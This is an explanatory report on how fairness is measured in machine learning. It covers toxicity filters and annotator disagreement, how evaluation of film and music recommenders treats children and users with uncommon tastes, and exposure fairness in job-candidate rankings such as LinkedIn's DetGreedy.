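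Group DRO may be more complicated than necessary. Idrissi and colleagues got 72.0% on CivilComments by sampling every group equally often, and 71.8% by discarding comments from the larger groups until all groups were the same size. They also tested three other benchmarks: the celebrity photographs, pictures of birds on land or water, and pairs of sentences that may contradict each other. Across all four benchmarks, discarding data averaged 78.8%, group DRO 80.5% and ordinary training 73.5%. Group DRO was clearly better only on the sentence pairs, and it took about seven times as long to train as the method that discarded data.

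A better underlying model can also narrow the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reports that this gap was "almost half to a third smaller" for Jigsaw's newer models than for an older language model trained with robust methods.

### Choosing a model by its worst group

Idrissi and colleagues chose among candidate models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. When they used average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on the test set fell by 10.4 to 24.4 points, depending on the training method.

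This is the drop of over 20% that Yang and colleagues cite, but only one of the seven methods lost that much, the one that discarded comments, regardless of group, until there were as many toxic as harmless ones. Ordinary training lost 15.6 points and group DRO lost 14.9, averaged over the four benchmarks.

These losses are still larger than the benefit of group DRO. Ordinary training reached 73.5% when the researchers chose the model by its score on the worst group, while group DRO reached 65.6% when they chose by the average score. A developer with few group labels may therefore do better using them to choose a model than to train one.

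Some developers have no group labels. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models and tested ways of choosing among them without group labels. The most successful rule was to pick the model with the highest worst-class accuracy. For a comment filter, this is its accuracy on toxic comments or on harmless ones, whichever is lower. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with picking the model that was best for the worst group.

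| Rule for choosing | CivilComments | Average of six data sets |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Overall AUROC | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 13.7 | 15.0 |

Worst-class accuracy probably works because models often reach high overall accuracy by neglecting a rare outcome, which hurts every group that has few examples of that outcome. It would help much less with the problem that Perspective's users found. If 2% of harmless comments mention gay people and a filter wrongly flags all of them, its accuracy on harmless comments falls by only two points. If its accuracy on toxic comments is still lower, its worst-class accuracy does not change.

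Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision for any class. This can happen when a filter flags more comments overall, which adds false alarms. Both figures matter to anyone concerned about filters removing harmless comments.

How much the selection rule matters depends on the type of model. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2022) compared 17 kinds of model on eight tabular data sets, such as income and recidivism records. Decision-tree methods generally matched or beat group DRO on worst-group accuracy without any special training. They also did consistently well whichever metric the researchers used to choose a model, whereas methods designed for fairness or robustness often did well on one metric and badly on another.

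### When groups are many and small

The more small groups a developer tests, the more likely one is to score badly by chance, as with the chest X-rays. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 64 groups, and the test set has 20 cases from each, there is an 88% chance that at least one group will score 60% or lower. Differences between models' worst-group scores may therefore be due to chance. Even with the 16 groups in CivilComments, *WILDS* notes that results vary more because they come from a smaller part of the data.

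In December 2025, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues tested a remedy in *Stylized Meta-Album*. They redrew photographs in different visual styles and treated each combination of subject and style as a group, so eight subjects and eight styles made 64 groups. In the training data, each subject appeared mostly in one style, which made models likely to rely on style. They then chose models by the mean accuracy of the three worst groups instead of the accuracy of the single worst group.

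In their main test, on pictures of textures, this rule led to better worst-group accuracy once there were at least four subjects and four styles, or 16 groups. With 64 groups, even choosing by overall accuracy worked slightly better than choosing by worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was often close to zero for every setting they tried, so it was little help in finding a good one.

Averaging the three worst groups makes the score steadier, but gains for two of them can then offset a loss for the worst. Visual styles only stand in for groups of people. The researchers also balanced the groups in their validation and test sets, which is rarely possible with real minorities.

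### When annotators disagree

All these metrics count a filter as wrong when it disagrees with the label, but people often disagree about whether a comment is hateful. Developers usually ask several annotators and keep the majority's answer. If two call a post offensive and one calls it hate speech, the label is "offensive", and the third annotator's answer doesn't affect the metrics.

A minority has little influence over such votes. Suppose 10% of annotators belong to a group, and three random annotators judge each post. Group members will be the majority on only 2.8% of posts. On the rest, they can decide the label only if someone outside the group agrees with them. Breaking the results down by group afterwards will not help, because accuracy for each group is still measured against the majority's labels.

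Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied this problem in HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts. Three annotators had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on almost half. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, the annotators were split only between hate speech and offensive, the boundary the paper emphasises. In the other 57.4%, at least one annotator had called the post normal. The significance test the paper cites shows that annotators disagreed more often about some categories than others, not that 42.6% is unusually high.

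The researchers trained BERT in three ways: on the majority's label, on the share of votes for each label, and with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. In the third, they averaged the outputs to make a prediction.

| | Majority label | Vote shares | Separate annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Posts on which annotators agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
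| Disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Disputed posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence in wrong answers at the hate/offensive boundary | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Overall accuracy does not show that the filter's accuracy differed by at least 22 points between posts the annotators agreed on and posts they disagreed on, and neither alternative to majority labels closed this gap. Modelling the annotators separately did make the filter less confident when it was wrong, so a website could use the filter's confidence to decide which posts to send to a human moderator.

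Low accuracy on disputed posts is hard to interpret, however, because the test treats the majority's label as correct and counts a prediction matching the outvoted annotator as an error. About 30% of predictions on disputed posts matched a minority opinion, whichever training method the researchers used. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the 106 outputs may have erased minority views again.

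Carelessness does not seem to explain all the disagreement. Annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels, and those who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive highlighted much the same words as those who agreed, so they may have drawn the line in different places. But with only three annotators per post, the researchers could not rule out mistakes. They also had no information about who the annotators were, so the study does not show that the outvoted annotators belonged to minority groups. It covers one data set and one type of model, and its suggestion that votes on language models' answers have the same problem is untested.

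Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the three categories with a scale of harm and recruiting annotators from the communities that the posts target. Recruiting them would give those communities more say in the labels, but would also expose the annotators to large amounts of abuse directed at people like themselves. The researchers say the work should at least be voluntary and properly paid, with clear warnings and mental-health support.

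## Film and music recommenders judged by the average user

Developers test film and music recommenders against each user's own choices, not against a majority vote like the one annotators use to label abusive comments. But developers usually average the results over all users, so larger groups affect the score more. Popular films and songs also make up most of the choices in the test, so a recommender can score well by suggesting what the majority already likes.

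Recommendation quality differs by age, sex and country, but most demographic traits predict it less well than how much people use a service and how popular their tastes are. Nearly all the evidence comes from records of what people watched or played, which do not measure whether they were happy with the recommendations.

### Predicting hidden choices

A recommender picks items for each user, usually from patterns in what many people have watched, played or rated. Developers can try a new one on a sample of live users, but this takes weeks and may give those users worse recommendations. They therefore test it first on old data, which they call offline evaluation. Castells and Jannach (2023), in *Recommender Systems*, describe the usual procedure, which has four steps:

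1. Hide some of the users' past choices, often a fifth.
2. Train the recommender on the rest and have it rank items that each user has not yet chosen.
3. Score each user's list by where the hidden choices appear in it.
4. Average the scores over all users.

Two common scores are mean reciprocal rank (MRR) and normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). The reciprocal rank of a list is 1 divided by the position of the first hidden choice, and MRR is the mean over users. NDCG counts every hidden choice in the list. A hidden choice at position r adds 1 ÷ log₂(r + 1) to the total, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.39 for fifth. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

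Suppose two recommenders each suggest five films to a user with two hidden choices.

| | Positions of the hidden choices | Reciprocal rank | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender 1 | 2nd and 5th | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Recommender 2 | 1st only | 1.00 | 0.61 |

Recommender 1 scores slightly higher on NDCG, earning 1.02 points out of a possible 1.63 compared with 1 for recommender 2, but recommender 2 scores much higher on reciprocal rank.

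Both averages count every user once, whereas an average over ratings gives more weight to people who rate a lot. This matters for children, the subject of *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2025). In Book-Crossing, a collection of readers' book ratings, children are 7.2% of users but account for only 2.9% of recorded interactions, so an average over interactions would give them less than half the weight of an average over users.

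### Differences by age, sex and country

In *The Demographics of Cool*, Ekstrand and Pera (2017) compared groups of users in two data sets. MovieLens-1M has a million film ratings by 6,040 people, and their Last.FM data record how often 359,347 people played each artist. Most users in both were men. The largest age group was 25 to 34 on MovieLens and 18 to 24 on Last.FM.

Ekstrand and Pera tested four kinds of recommender. One listed the most popular items. Another suggested items similar to those the user had chosen, and a third suggested items that similar users had chosen. The last, matrix factorisation, described each user and item by 40 numbers learned from the data and suggested the items whose numbers best matched the user's. They calculated MRR for each group, for all users together, and as a group-balanced average.

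Results were broadly similar across groups, but several recommenders did moderately better for the dominant group, and the average over all users stayed closest to that group's result. On Last.FM, the item-similarity method worked better with play counts for some age groups, while for others it worked better with a simple record of which artists the user had played. A developer choosing one version for everyone would therefore have to favour some ages over others. This is a weaker finding than showing that the version with the better overall average has the larger gap between groups.

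A larger follow-up by Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, found significant differences in recommendation quality between men and women in both data sets and between age groups in one. Larger groups sometimes got better recommendations, but not always. A small group may still get good recommendations if its members like much the same things as everyone else.

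Neophytou and colleagues (2021) repeated and extended the analysis in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*. Recommendation quality fell steadily with age, was lower for women than for men, and was higher for people from countries with more users in the data. But some of these differences did not hold up under MRR or rank-biased precision, another score that gives more weight to the top of the list.

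The strongest predictors of recommendation quality were how much a person had used the service and how popular the items they chose were. Both also varied between demographic groups. If older listeners tend to play less popular music, for example, their tastes explain part of the age gap. They would still get worse recommendations, but a developer might help them more by improving the service for anyone with uncommon tastes than by adding age to the model.

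### Uncommon tastes in groups of equal size

Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, separated the effect of taste from the effect of group size. In each of three data sets, Kowald divided 3,000 users into three equal groups by how much they favoured popular items. The table shows results for a recommender that relies on similar users. Error is the average difference between predicted and actual ratings. The last two columns show how much more popular the recommended items were than those the group had chosen before.

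| Interest in popular items | Error, Last.fm (scale 1 to 1,000) | Error, MovieLens (1 to 5) | Error, MyAnimeList (1 to 10) | Rise in popularity, MovieLens | Rise in popularity, MyAnimeList |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54.3 | 0.80 | 1.37 | 64% | 74% |
| Medium | 46.8 | 0.75 | 1.34 | 37% | 22% |
| High | 49.8 | 0.72 | 1.31 | 20% | 8% |

The group with the least interest in popular items had the largest error in every data set, and a second algorithm gave the same result. Weighting the groups equally would not have changed the average error, because the groups were already equal in size.

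On MovieLens the gap was less than a tenth of a star, which few users would notice. The error also measures the accuracy of predicted ratings, not the quality of the lists that people see. The rise in popularity is more striking, although some of the difference is unavoidable, because a recommender can't suggest films much more popular than the ones people watch if they already watch the most popular films.

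### One new recommender, four scores

*Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz, 2023) includes a case study, based on MovieLens data, of a hypothetical service considering replacing its item-similarity recommender with matrix factorisation. The researchers tested both on 1,500 users, hiding five of each user's ratings. Their main score was rank-biased precision, which assumes that a user moves from one item to the next with a fixed probability, here 0.8. A lower probability gives more weight to the top of the list.

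| | Existing recommender | New recommender | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-biased precision (0.8) | 0.057 | 0.061 | 0.071 |
| Rank-biased precision (0.5) | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.030 |
| NDCG | 0.261 | 0.286 | below 0.001 |
| MRR | 0.237 | 0.223 | 0.172 |

The existing recommender served women noticeably worse than men. The new one closed that gap, and most of its gain on the main score came from better recommendations for women. Men did no worse on average. A developer would have adopted the new recommender if choosing by NDCG, but kept the existing one if choosing by MRR.

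A developer who looked only for a significant gain on the main score might also have rejected the new recommender. When the researchers repeated the test 50 times with different random splits of the data, the overall gain was unstable, but the gap between men and women narrowed consistently. The researchers warn against searching through groups until one shows an improvement. About 30% of users got worse recommendations from the new recommender.

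### When a list of hits beats a perfect recommender

People can choose only what they have heard of, and they are more likely to have heard of popular items. *Popularity Bias in CF-Based Multimedia Recommender Systems* cites earlier work that found more than 80% of the ratings in MovieLens-1M were for popular films. Most of the choices hidden for testing are therefore popular too. If a recommender suggests an obscure film that the user would love but has never seen, the test counts the suggestion as a mistake.

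Suppose a woman would enjoy 200 films in a catalogue but has seen only 20 of them, mostly hits, and four of those 20 are hidden from the recommender for testing. A perfect recommender would exclude the 16 films it has on record and suggest ten of the other 184, so its list would include on average only 0.2 of the hidden four. A list of ten hits might include two of the hidden films and five that she would dislike. That list would contain about nine times as many hidden films as the perfect recommender's, even though she would enjoy only half as many of its suggestions.

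Tian and Ekstrand (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, simulated this problem. They generated a full set of likes for each simulated user, then the smaller set of items the user had tried. In some versions users tried the items they liked at random, and in others they were more likely to try popular ones. The researchers tuned these simulations to resemble real data on films, music albums and video games. They hid a fifth of the items each user had tried, then compared a perfect recommender with a list of the most popular items.

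For video games, in the version that best matched the real data, the perfect recommender's results over 100 runs depended on the score:

| Score | Runs in which the perfect recommender won |
|---|---|
| Precision in the top 50 | 100% |
| NDCG | 85% |
| Recall in the top 50 | 5% |
| MRR | 0% |

Tian and Ekstrand consider this their most realistic case, because the game data appeared to include everyone, while the film and music data left out people with few ratings. But in their simulation, liking one game did not change the chance of liking another, and many recommenders depend on such connections. When they assumed that tastes were connected, the perfect recommender won at least 89% of the time on every score in all three data sets. Offline evaluation can therefore lead people to choose the wrong recommender, but nobody knows how often this happens.

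Even when the perfect recommender scored higher than the popularity list, the test usually understated its precision and MRR by more than the list's. Developers may have a recommender that, though imperfect, is better at finding unfamiliar items, and the test will tend to undervalue it. People with uncommon tastes are probably harmed most by this, though the simulation did not divide users into groups.

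### Simpson's paradox and the influence of the old recommender

A service's existing recommender also affects the data, because users mostly respond to what it shows them. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2020) argues that developers may therefore favor a new recommender for resembling the old one.

Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern appears in several groups but disappears or reverses in the combined data. In a well-known comparison of two treatments for kidney stones, one worked better on both small and large stones. The other had the higher overall success rate because doctors had used it more often on small stones, which are easier to treat.

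Jadidinejad and colleagues found a similar reversal in recommendation data. One recommender could do better on most of the interactions between users and items, but lose its lead when the researchers added the few items that the old system had shown most often. An example with invented scores shows how:

| | Ordinary items (90% of hidden choices) | Heavily promoted items (10%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
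| Recommender 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.210 |
| Recommender 2 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.224 |

Recommender 2 does better overall because it predicts the promoted items much better. This is a looser version of the paradox than the kidney-stone case, where the same treatment was better in both groups. If recommender 1 were better on both kinds of item, it would also be better overall, because the weights are the same for both recommenders.

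One way to correct for the old system is to divide each hidden choice's score by the probability that the system would have shown that item to the user. An item with a 1% chance of being shown then counts 100 times as much as one that the system always showed. A few rarely shown items can dominate the result, and developers usually have only rough estimates of the probabilities. Jadidinejad and colleagues instead grouped items with similar probabilities and evaluated recommenders within each group.

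Tests of the new method used two data sets, Yahoo! and Coat, for which users had also rated items chosen at random. Random selection removes the old system's influence, so these ratings give a fairer ranking of recommenders. The new method agreed with that ranking better than standard evaluation did, by 14% on Yahoo! and 40% on Coat. The rankings are for users as a whole, so the improvement does not show whether any minority would be better served.

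### How a correction changed which groups looked well served

Ekstrand and Pera had already tried to correct for popularity in their 2017 study by selecting the test data by item instead of by user, which reduces the influence of popular items. Several of the smaller groups, especially age groups, then scored substantially higher than the larger ones.

In the ordinary test, the recommenders appeared to favour the largest groups, but in the corrected test on the same data, they appeared to favour some of the smaller ones. A different correction for popularity made little difference to the ordinary results. Ekstrand and Pera could not say which test came closer to users' real experience.

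Missing data are a serious problem when developers measure a recommender's performance separately for each group. Nobody knows whether a user in the test set would have liked most of the items, whereas doctors can in principle check whether a patient in a medical test set was ill. The apparent gap between groups therefore depends partly on how developers deal with the missing answers.

### When badly served users leave

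A small difference in quality may grow if dissatisfied people stop using a service. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled this process for machine-learning systems in general. Their model repeats the following steps:

1. The developer trains the system to minimise average loss over its current users.
2. Some users in each group leave, and more of them leave when the group's loss is high.
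3. New users join.
4. The developer trains the system again on whoever is now using it.

For each group, the expected number of users in the next round is

current users × share who stay + new users.

A simplified example shows how this can hurt a minority. Suppose a film service shows everyone the same mix of comedies and horror films. Group A wants only comedies and group B only horror. A group's loss is the square of the share of films shown that it does not want. Each month, each group gains 100 new users, and the share of its members who leave equals its loss. Average loss is lowest when the share of horror films equals group B's share of users.

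| Month | Users in A | Users in B | B's share | Loss for A | Loss for B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 400 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 604 | 356 | 37% | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 621 | 315 | 34% | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 651 | 276 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 693 | 240 | 26% | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The service gets worse for group B every month, but its average loss falls because the people it serves worst are leaving. If the groups had started with equal numbers, the service would have treated them equally at first, but a small chance imbalance would then have grown. In Hashimoto and colleagues' model, a system that starts out fair can become unfair in this way.

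The service could instead minimise the loss of the worse-served group by showing equal numbers of comedies and horror films. Both groups would then have a loss of 0.25. B would stay at 400 users, and A would fall to 463 after four months. The service would have 863 users, compared with 933 under the original policy, so a company that cared only about total users would have a reason to let B shrink.

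Hashimoto and colleagues propose a related remedy for developers who do not know which group each user belongs to. They train the system to do well on the mix of users it serves worst, considering only mixes close to the one in the data. In a real text-autocomplete task, this improved satisfaction among users from a minority group.

The remedy may also depend on why people leave. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) studies how groups grow or shrink under different fairness criteria. In its examples, users stay if a system recognises their voice correctly, and applicants stay if a lender approves them. A criterion that equalises something other than what makes people stay might not keep the smaller group from shrinking.

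A film recommender can give each user a different list, so it does not have to make the stark choice in the example. The risk is probably greatest for new users, because the service knows little about them and may offer them whatever is popular. But the model assumes that people leave when the service is bad for them, and does not show that any film or music service has lost a minority of its users this way.

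### Findings from 2025 and 2026

In an earlier study of music listening, Ungruh and colleagues measured how adults' data affects children's recommendations by training recommenders once on data from people of all ages and once on children's data alone. Most matched children's tastes reasonably well even when adults were included, but for some, the adults' data pulled recommendations away from what children liked. The 2025 study extends the method to films, books and another music dataset. Children provide only 2.8% of the ratings in MovieLens-1M, so a recommender could serve them badly with little effect on its average performance.

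Gaps between men and women also depend on the score. *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) is about deliberate manipulation, but it also gives results for two neural recommenders before any attack:

| | Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | NDCG | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| MovieLens | Precision | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| Last.FM | NDCG | 0.246 | 0.244 |
| Last.FM | Precision | 0.109 | 0.091 |

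On Last.FM, NDCG was less than 1% higher for men than for women, but precision was 20% higher, possibly because men had more hidden choices. A list of ten songs can have a precision of at most 20% for a user with two hidden choices. NDCG partly corrects for this by comparing each user's score with the best possible score for that user.

*Stairway to Fairness* (2025) groups users by combinations of traits, such as age, sex and country, in three data sets. One data set has only 523 test users in 36 groups, or about 15 per group, so its group results depend heavily on chance, as with the chest X-rays. The study also compares fairness between groups with fairness between individuals, because equal group averages can hide large differences within each group. For example, if half the men and half the women get excellent recommendations and everyone else gets useless ones, the averages for men and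 women are equal.

### What past choices cannot show

Public data sets leave out many of the people whom recommenders may serve worst. MovieLens-1M includes only users who rated at least 20 films, so anyone who gave up after a few bad suggestions is missing. Researchers often remove more people. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) excludes under-18s to avoid processing children's data, and drops people with missing demographic details or too few recorded choices. There are good reasons for these exclusions, but they remove children and occasional users from the test.

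A correct prediction may also be of little use. Castells and Jannach give the example of recommending "Yesterday" to a Beatles fan, who almost certainly likes the song but already knows it and could easily find it. The same suggestion might be welcome in a playlist for a long drive. Offline scores count it as a success in both cases.

Companies can learn more from an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the new recommender or the old one and compare how the two groups behave. Castells and Jannach report that offline and online test results are often only weakly related, or not related at all. An A/B test can measure how many people keep using the service, which can't be predicted reliably from records of past choices. But a company that looks only at the average could still choose a recommender that drives away a small group, as long as it keeps enough people in a larger one.

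## Job-candidate rankings and small differences in score

A site that ranks job candidates affects both the recruiters who use the list and the people on it. Developers usually judge the list by how useful it is to recruiters, with metrics such as NDCG. NDCG does not measure how much attention each candidate gets. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that a ranking can have a high NDCG while systematically placing one group lower.

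Candidates with almost equal scores can get very different amounts of attention. In the example below, women score 0.03 lower than men on average but get 45% less attention, and this ranking rates higher on the standard metric than every fairer one. LinkedIn changed its recruiter search to show men and women in proportion and found no significant loss of business. It did not report whether recruiters contacted or hired more women.

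### Six applicants with similar scores

Recruiters look most closely at the top of a list, partly because they expect the best candidates to be there, as one recruiter explained in an interview for *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring* (2025). In web search, the top results get most of the clicks, often regardless of their relevance.

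Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define the exposure of a position as the share of users who look at it. They assume that position j has an exposure of 1/log₂(1 + j), the discount used in NDCG. In the following example, adapted from theirs, a relevance of 0.82 means that 82% of the employers who run the search would find the applicant suitable.

| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Exposure |
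|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The men's mean exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, which is 45% less. (Singh and Joachims put the difference at 30%, but their formula gives 45%.)

The discounted gain is the sum of each applicant's relevance multiplied by their exposure, which here is the number of suitable applicants an average employer sees. Sorting by relevance always maximises it. Swapping the man in third place with the woman in fourth would lower the gain by 0.01 × 0.07, or 0.0007, out of a total of 2.65. A developer who only maximises the gain will never make the swap, even though the loss is tiny.

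The table below compares other ways of ordering the same six people. The losses are a new calculation from the exposure formula.

| Order | Men's mean exposure | Women's mean exposure | Loss of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men first | 0.71 | 0.39 | none |
| Women first | 0.39 | 0.71 | 1.1% |
| Men first half the time, women first half the time | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.5% |
| Alternating, with a man first | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.2% |
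| Alternating, with a man first half the time and a woman first half the time | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.4% |

The last option equalises exposure with the smallest loss to the employer, and that loss matches the one Singh and Joachims report for their solution. The employer would see one fewer suitable applicant over about 89 searches.

### Three ways to share exposure

Equal exposure reduces the gain only slightly here because the applicants are nearly equally suitable. Singh and Joachims also consider a case in which the women have relevances of 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The criterion ignores relevance, so it would lead to the same alternating lists, but the gain would fall by about 21%.

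A second criterion requires each group's exposure to be proportional to its average relevance. In the original example, the men's average is 0.81 and the women's is 0.78, so the men would get a mean exposure of 0.56 and the women 0.54. But sometimes no ranking can satisfy this criterion. If the women's average were 0.02, the men would need about 40 times as much exposure as the women, and even putting all the men first gives them only 1.8 times as much. Singh and Joachims suggest adding more candidates to the list in such cases.

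Both criteria can leave large differences in exposure within a group. In the alternating lists, the top man has an average exposure of 0.82 and the third man 0.37, although their scores differ by only 0.02. That gap in exposure is wider than the original one between men and women.

In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) apply the proportional rule to individuals instead. No single list can satisfy it, because two equally good candidates cannot both be first. They therefore add up each person's attention and relevance over many rankings and require the totals to be proportional. If a taxi app shows only one driver per request, and two drivers have relevances of 0.6 and 0.4, the first should be shown for three of every five requests.

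Their method keeps a running total of the attention each person is owed. For each new search, it moves people with the largest shortfalls up the list, as long as the list's quality, measured by NDCG, stays above a chosen minimum. In one test, they treated Airbnb review ratings as relevance and assumed that only the top listing got any attention. Showing the same sorted list repeatedly made the unfairness grow steadily. With a loose enough limit on quality, reordering brought the unfairness close to zero about once every 3,944 searches in Boston, which matches the number of listings there. A job seeker who appears in only a few searches might wait a long time for their turn.

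### Choosing a list at random

A site can share exposure between groups by showing different lists to different recruiters. Singh and Joachims calculate how often to show each list:

1. Make a table with a row for each candidate and a column for each position. Each cell holds the probability that the candidate appears in that position, and every row and column adds up to 1.
2. Find the probabilities that give the highest expected gain while meeting the chosen fairness criterion. This is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently.
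3. Convert the table into a set of ordinary ranked lists, each with a probability of being shown. Such a set always exists, and for six candidates it needs at most 26 lists.
4. For each search, pick one list according to those probabilities.

For the six applicants, step 3 gives two lists, each with a probability of one half. To avoid confusing recruiters, Singh and Joachims suggest choosing the list based on the user's identity, so that the same person always sees the same list for the same search. The method guarantees fairness only on average, so if just one employer runs the search, one group will still get less exposure than the other.

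### LinkedIn's recruiter search

LinkedIn chose a simpler method that always produces the same list from the same scores. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the method reorders candidates after a machine-learning model has scored them by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire. The target is the share of men and women among everyone who meets the recruiter's search criteria. If 40% of those people are women, women should make up about 40% of the candidates from the top of the list down to any point.

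The algorithm, called DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. At position k, it multiplies k by each group's target share, then rounds the result down to get the group's minimum number of the first k places and up to get its maximum. If any groups are below their minimum, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from those groups. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

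With a target of half women, DetGreedy ranks the six applicants by alternating between men and women, starting with a man. This reduces the gain by only 0.2%, but the men still get a third more exposure than the women.

A small group may fare worse. If its members are 10% of the qualified candidates, a list can count as representative without including any of them in the first nine positions, so the group's best candidate could be ranked tenth in every search. That candidate's exposure would be 0.29, while the nine people above would average 0.47.

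LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, showing the reordered lists to a randomly chosen half.

| | Original ranking | Reordered ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew of the most under-represented gender in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

Skew is the logarithm of the ratio between a group's share of the list and its target share, so a skew of 0 means that the group has exactly its target share. The size of the improvement is unclear because Geyik and colleagues define skew with natural logarithms but use base 10 in their worked example. A skew of −0.259 corresponds to 77% of the target share with natural logarithms and 55% with base 10. After reordering, the share was at least 97% of the target with either base.

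The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn introduced the method for all recruiters worldwide. These totals for all candidates show that the change did not noticeably hurt the business, but they do not show whether women's share of the messages rose.

Reordering candidates by gender resembles adjusting test scores by group, which US law forbids employers to do. Geyik and colleagues say that legal and ethical considerations should guide the choice of target. Their algorithm accepts any target, including the gender mix of all candidates, qualified or not.

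### Whether recruiters choose differently

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested LinkedIn's ranking algorithm, DetGreedy, in a simulated hiring task. They asked 1,079 online participants to choose four people, in order of preference, from lists of seven men and three women. The profiles came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. Participants saw the candidates in TaskRabbit's order, in random order or in DetGreedy's order. The table shows the percentage of choices that were women.

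| | First choice: TaskRabbit | Random | DetGreedy | All four choices: TaskRabbit | Random | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving help | 10.3 | 22.0 | 27.7 | 23.3 | 27.3 | 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.9 |

DetGreedy made women much more likely to be the first choice, which matters most when an employer has one job to fill. It had less effect on which four candidates were chosen. Random order produced at least half of the improvement in first choices for shopping and moving help, and about half for event staffing, so much of the benefit may have come from no longer putting women near the bottom.

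The effect also depended on the candidates. DetGreedy helped women most when their profiles were similar to the men's but TaskRabbit had ranked them last. It helped less when the men had completed many more tasks. When the women had better profiles, participants already chose them about as often as the men, and the new order changed little. Participants were still less likely to choose women for moving help than for event staffing, even after the researchers accounted for rank and profile.

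The participants were not real employers, and the researchers chose lists with most of the women near the bottom. All ten candidates fitted on one page. Reordering could have a larger effect on a longer list, where recruiters might never reach the lower candidates.

Field data from Denmark show that recruiters do not simply follow a ranking. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 job openings at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, over 27 months. An AI system recommended 100 candidates for each job, and recruiters could look at these or go straight to their own searches. The site hid candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters.

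Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected from the available CVs by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. If recruiters had simply contacted the AI's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.70. Among the people they did contact from its list, it was 0.79. The ratio was 0.81 for recruiters who ignored the list. For recruiters who looked at the list first and then ran their own searches, it was 0.88 among the candidates those searches found.

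This does not prove that looking at the AI's list made recruiters fairer. They chose when to use it, often based on the industry or how hard the job seemed to fill, so the jobs in the two groups may have differed. Jobindex did not test a fairer ranking, and it does not know whom employers hired. The evidence that fairer exposure changes people's choices therefore comes mainly from the simulation, and none of these three studies measured how fairer exposure affects hiring.

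### Biased scores and assumed attention

Sharing exposure in proportion to relevance is fair only if the relevance scores are fair. Singh and Joachims acknowledge that the 0.03 gap in their example could arise because 3% of employers are biased against women. The proportional rule would then give women slightly less exposure because of that bias. Kaya and Bogers similarly suspect that Jobindex's system learned from data from a period when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photos.

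Biega and colleagues suggest giving everyone equal attention when people suspect the scores are biased but cannot correct them. This removes the effect of the bias on exposure, but it ignores any real differences in suitability. LinkedIn's method compares men's scores with women's at only some positions, but it keeps the model's order within each gender. Its target can also be biased if the recruiter's search criteria exclude suitable women.

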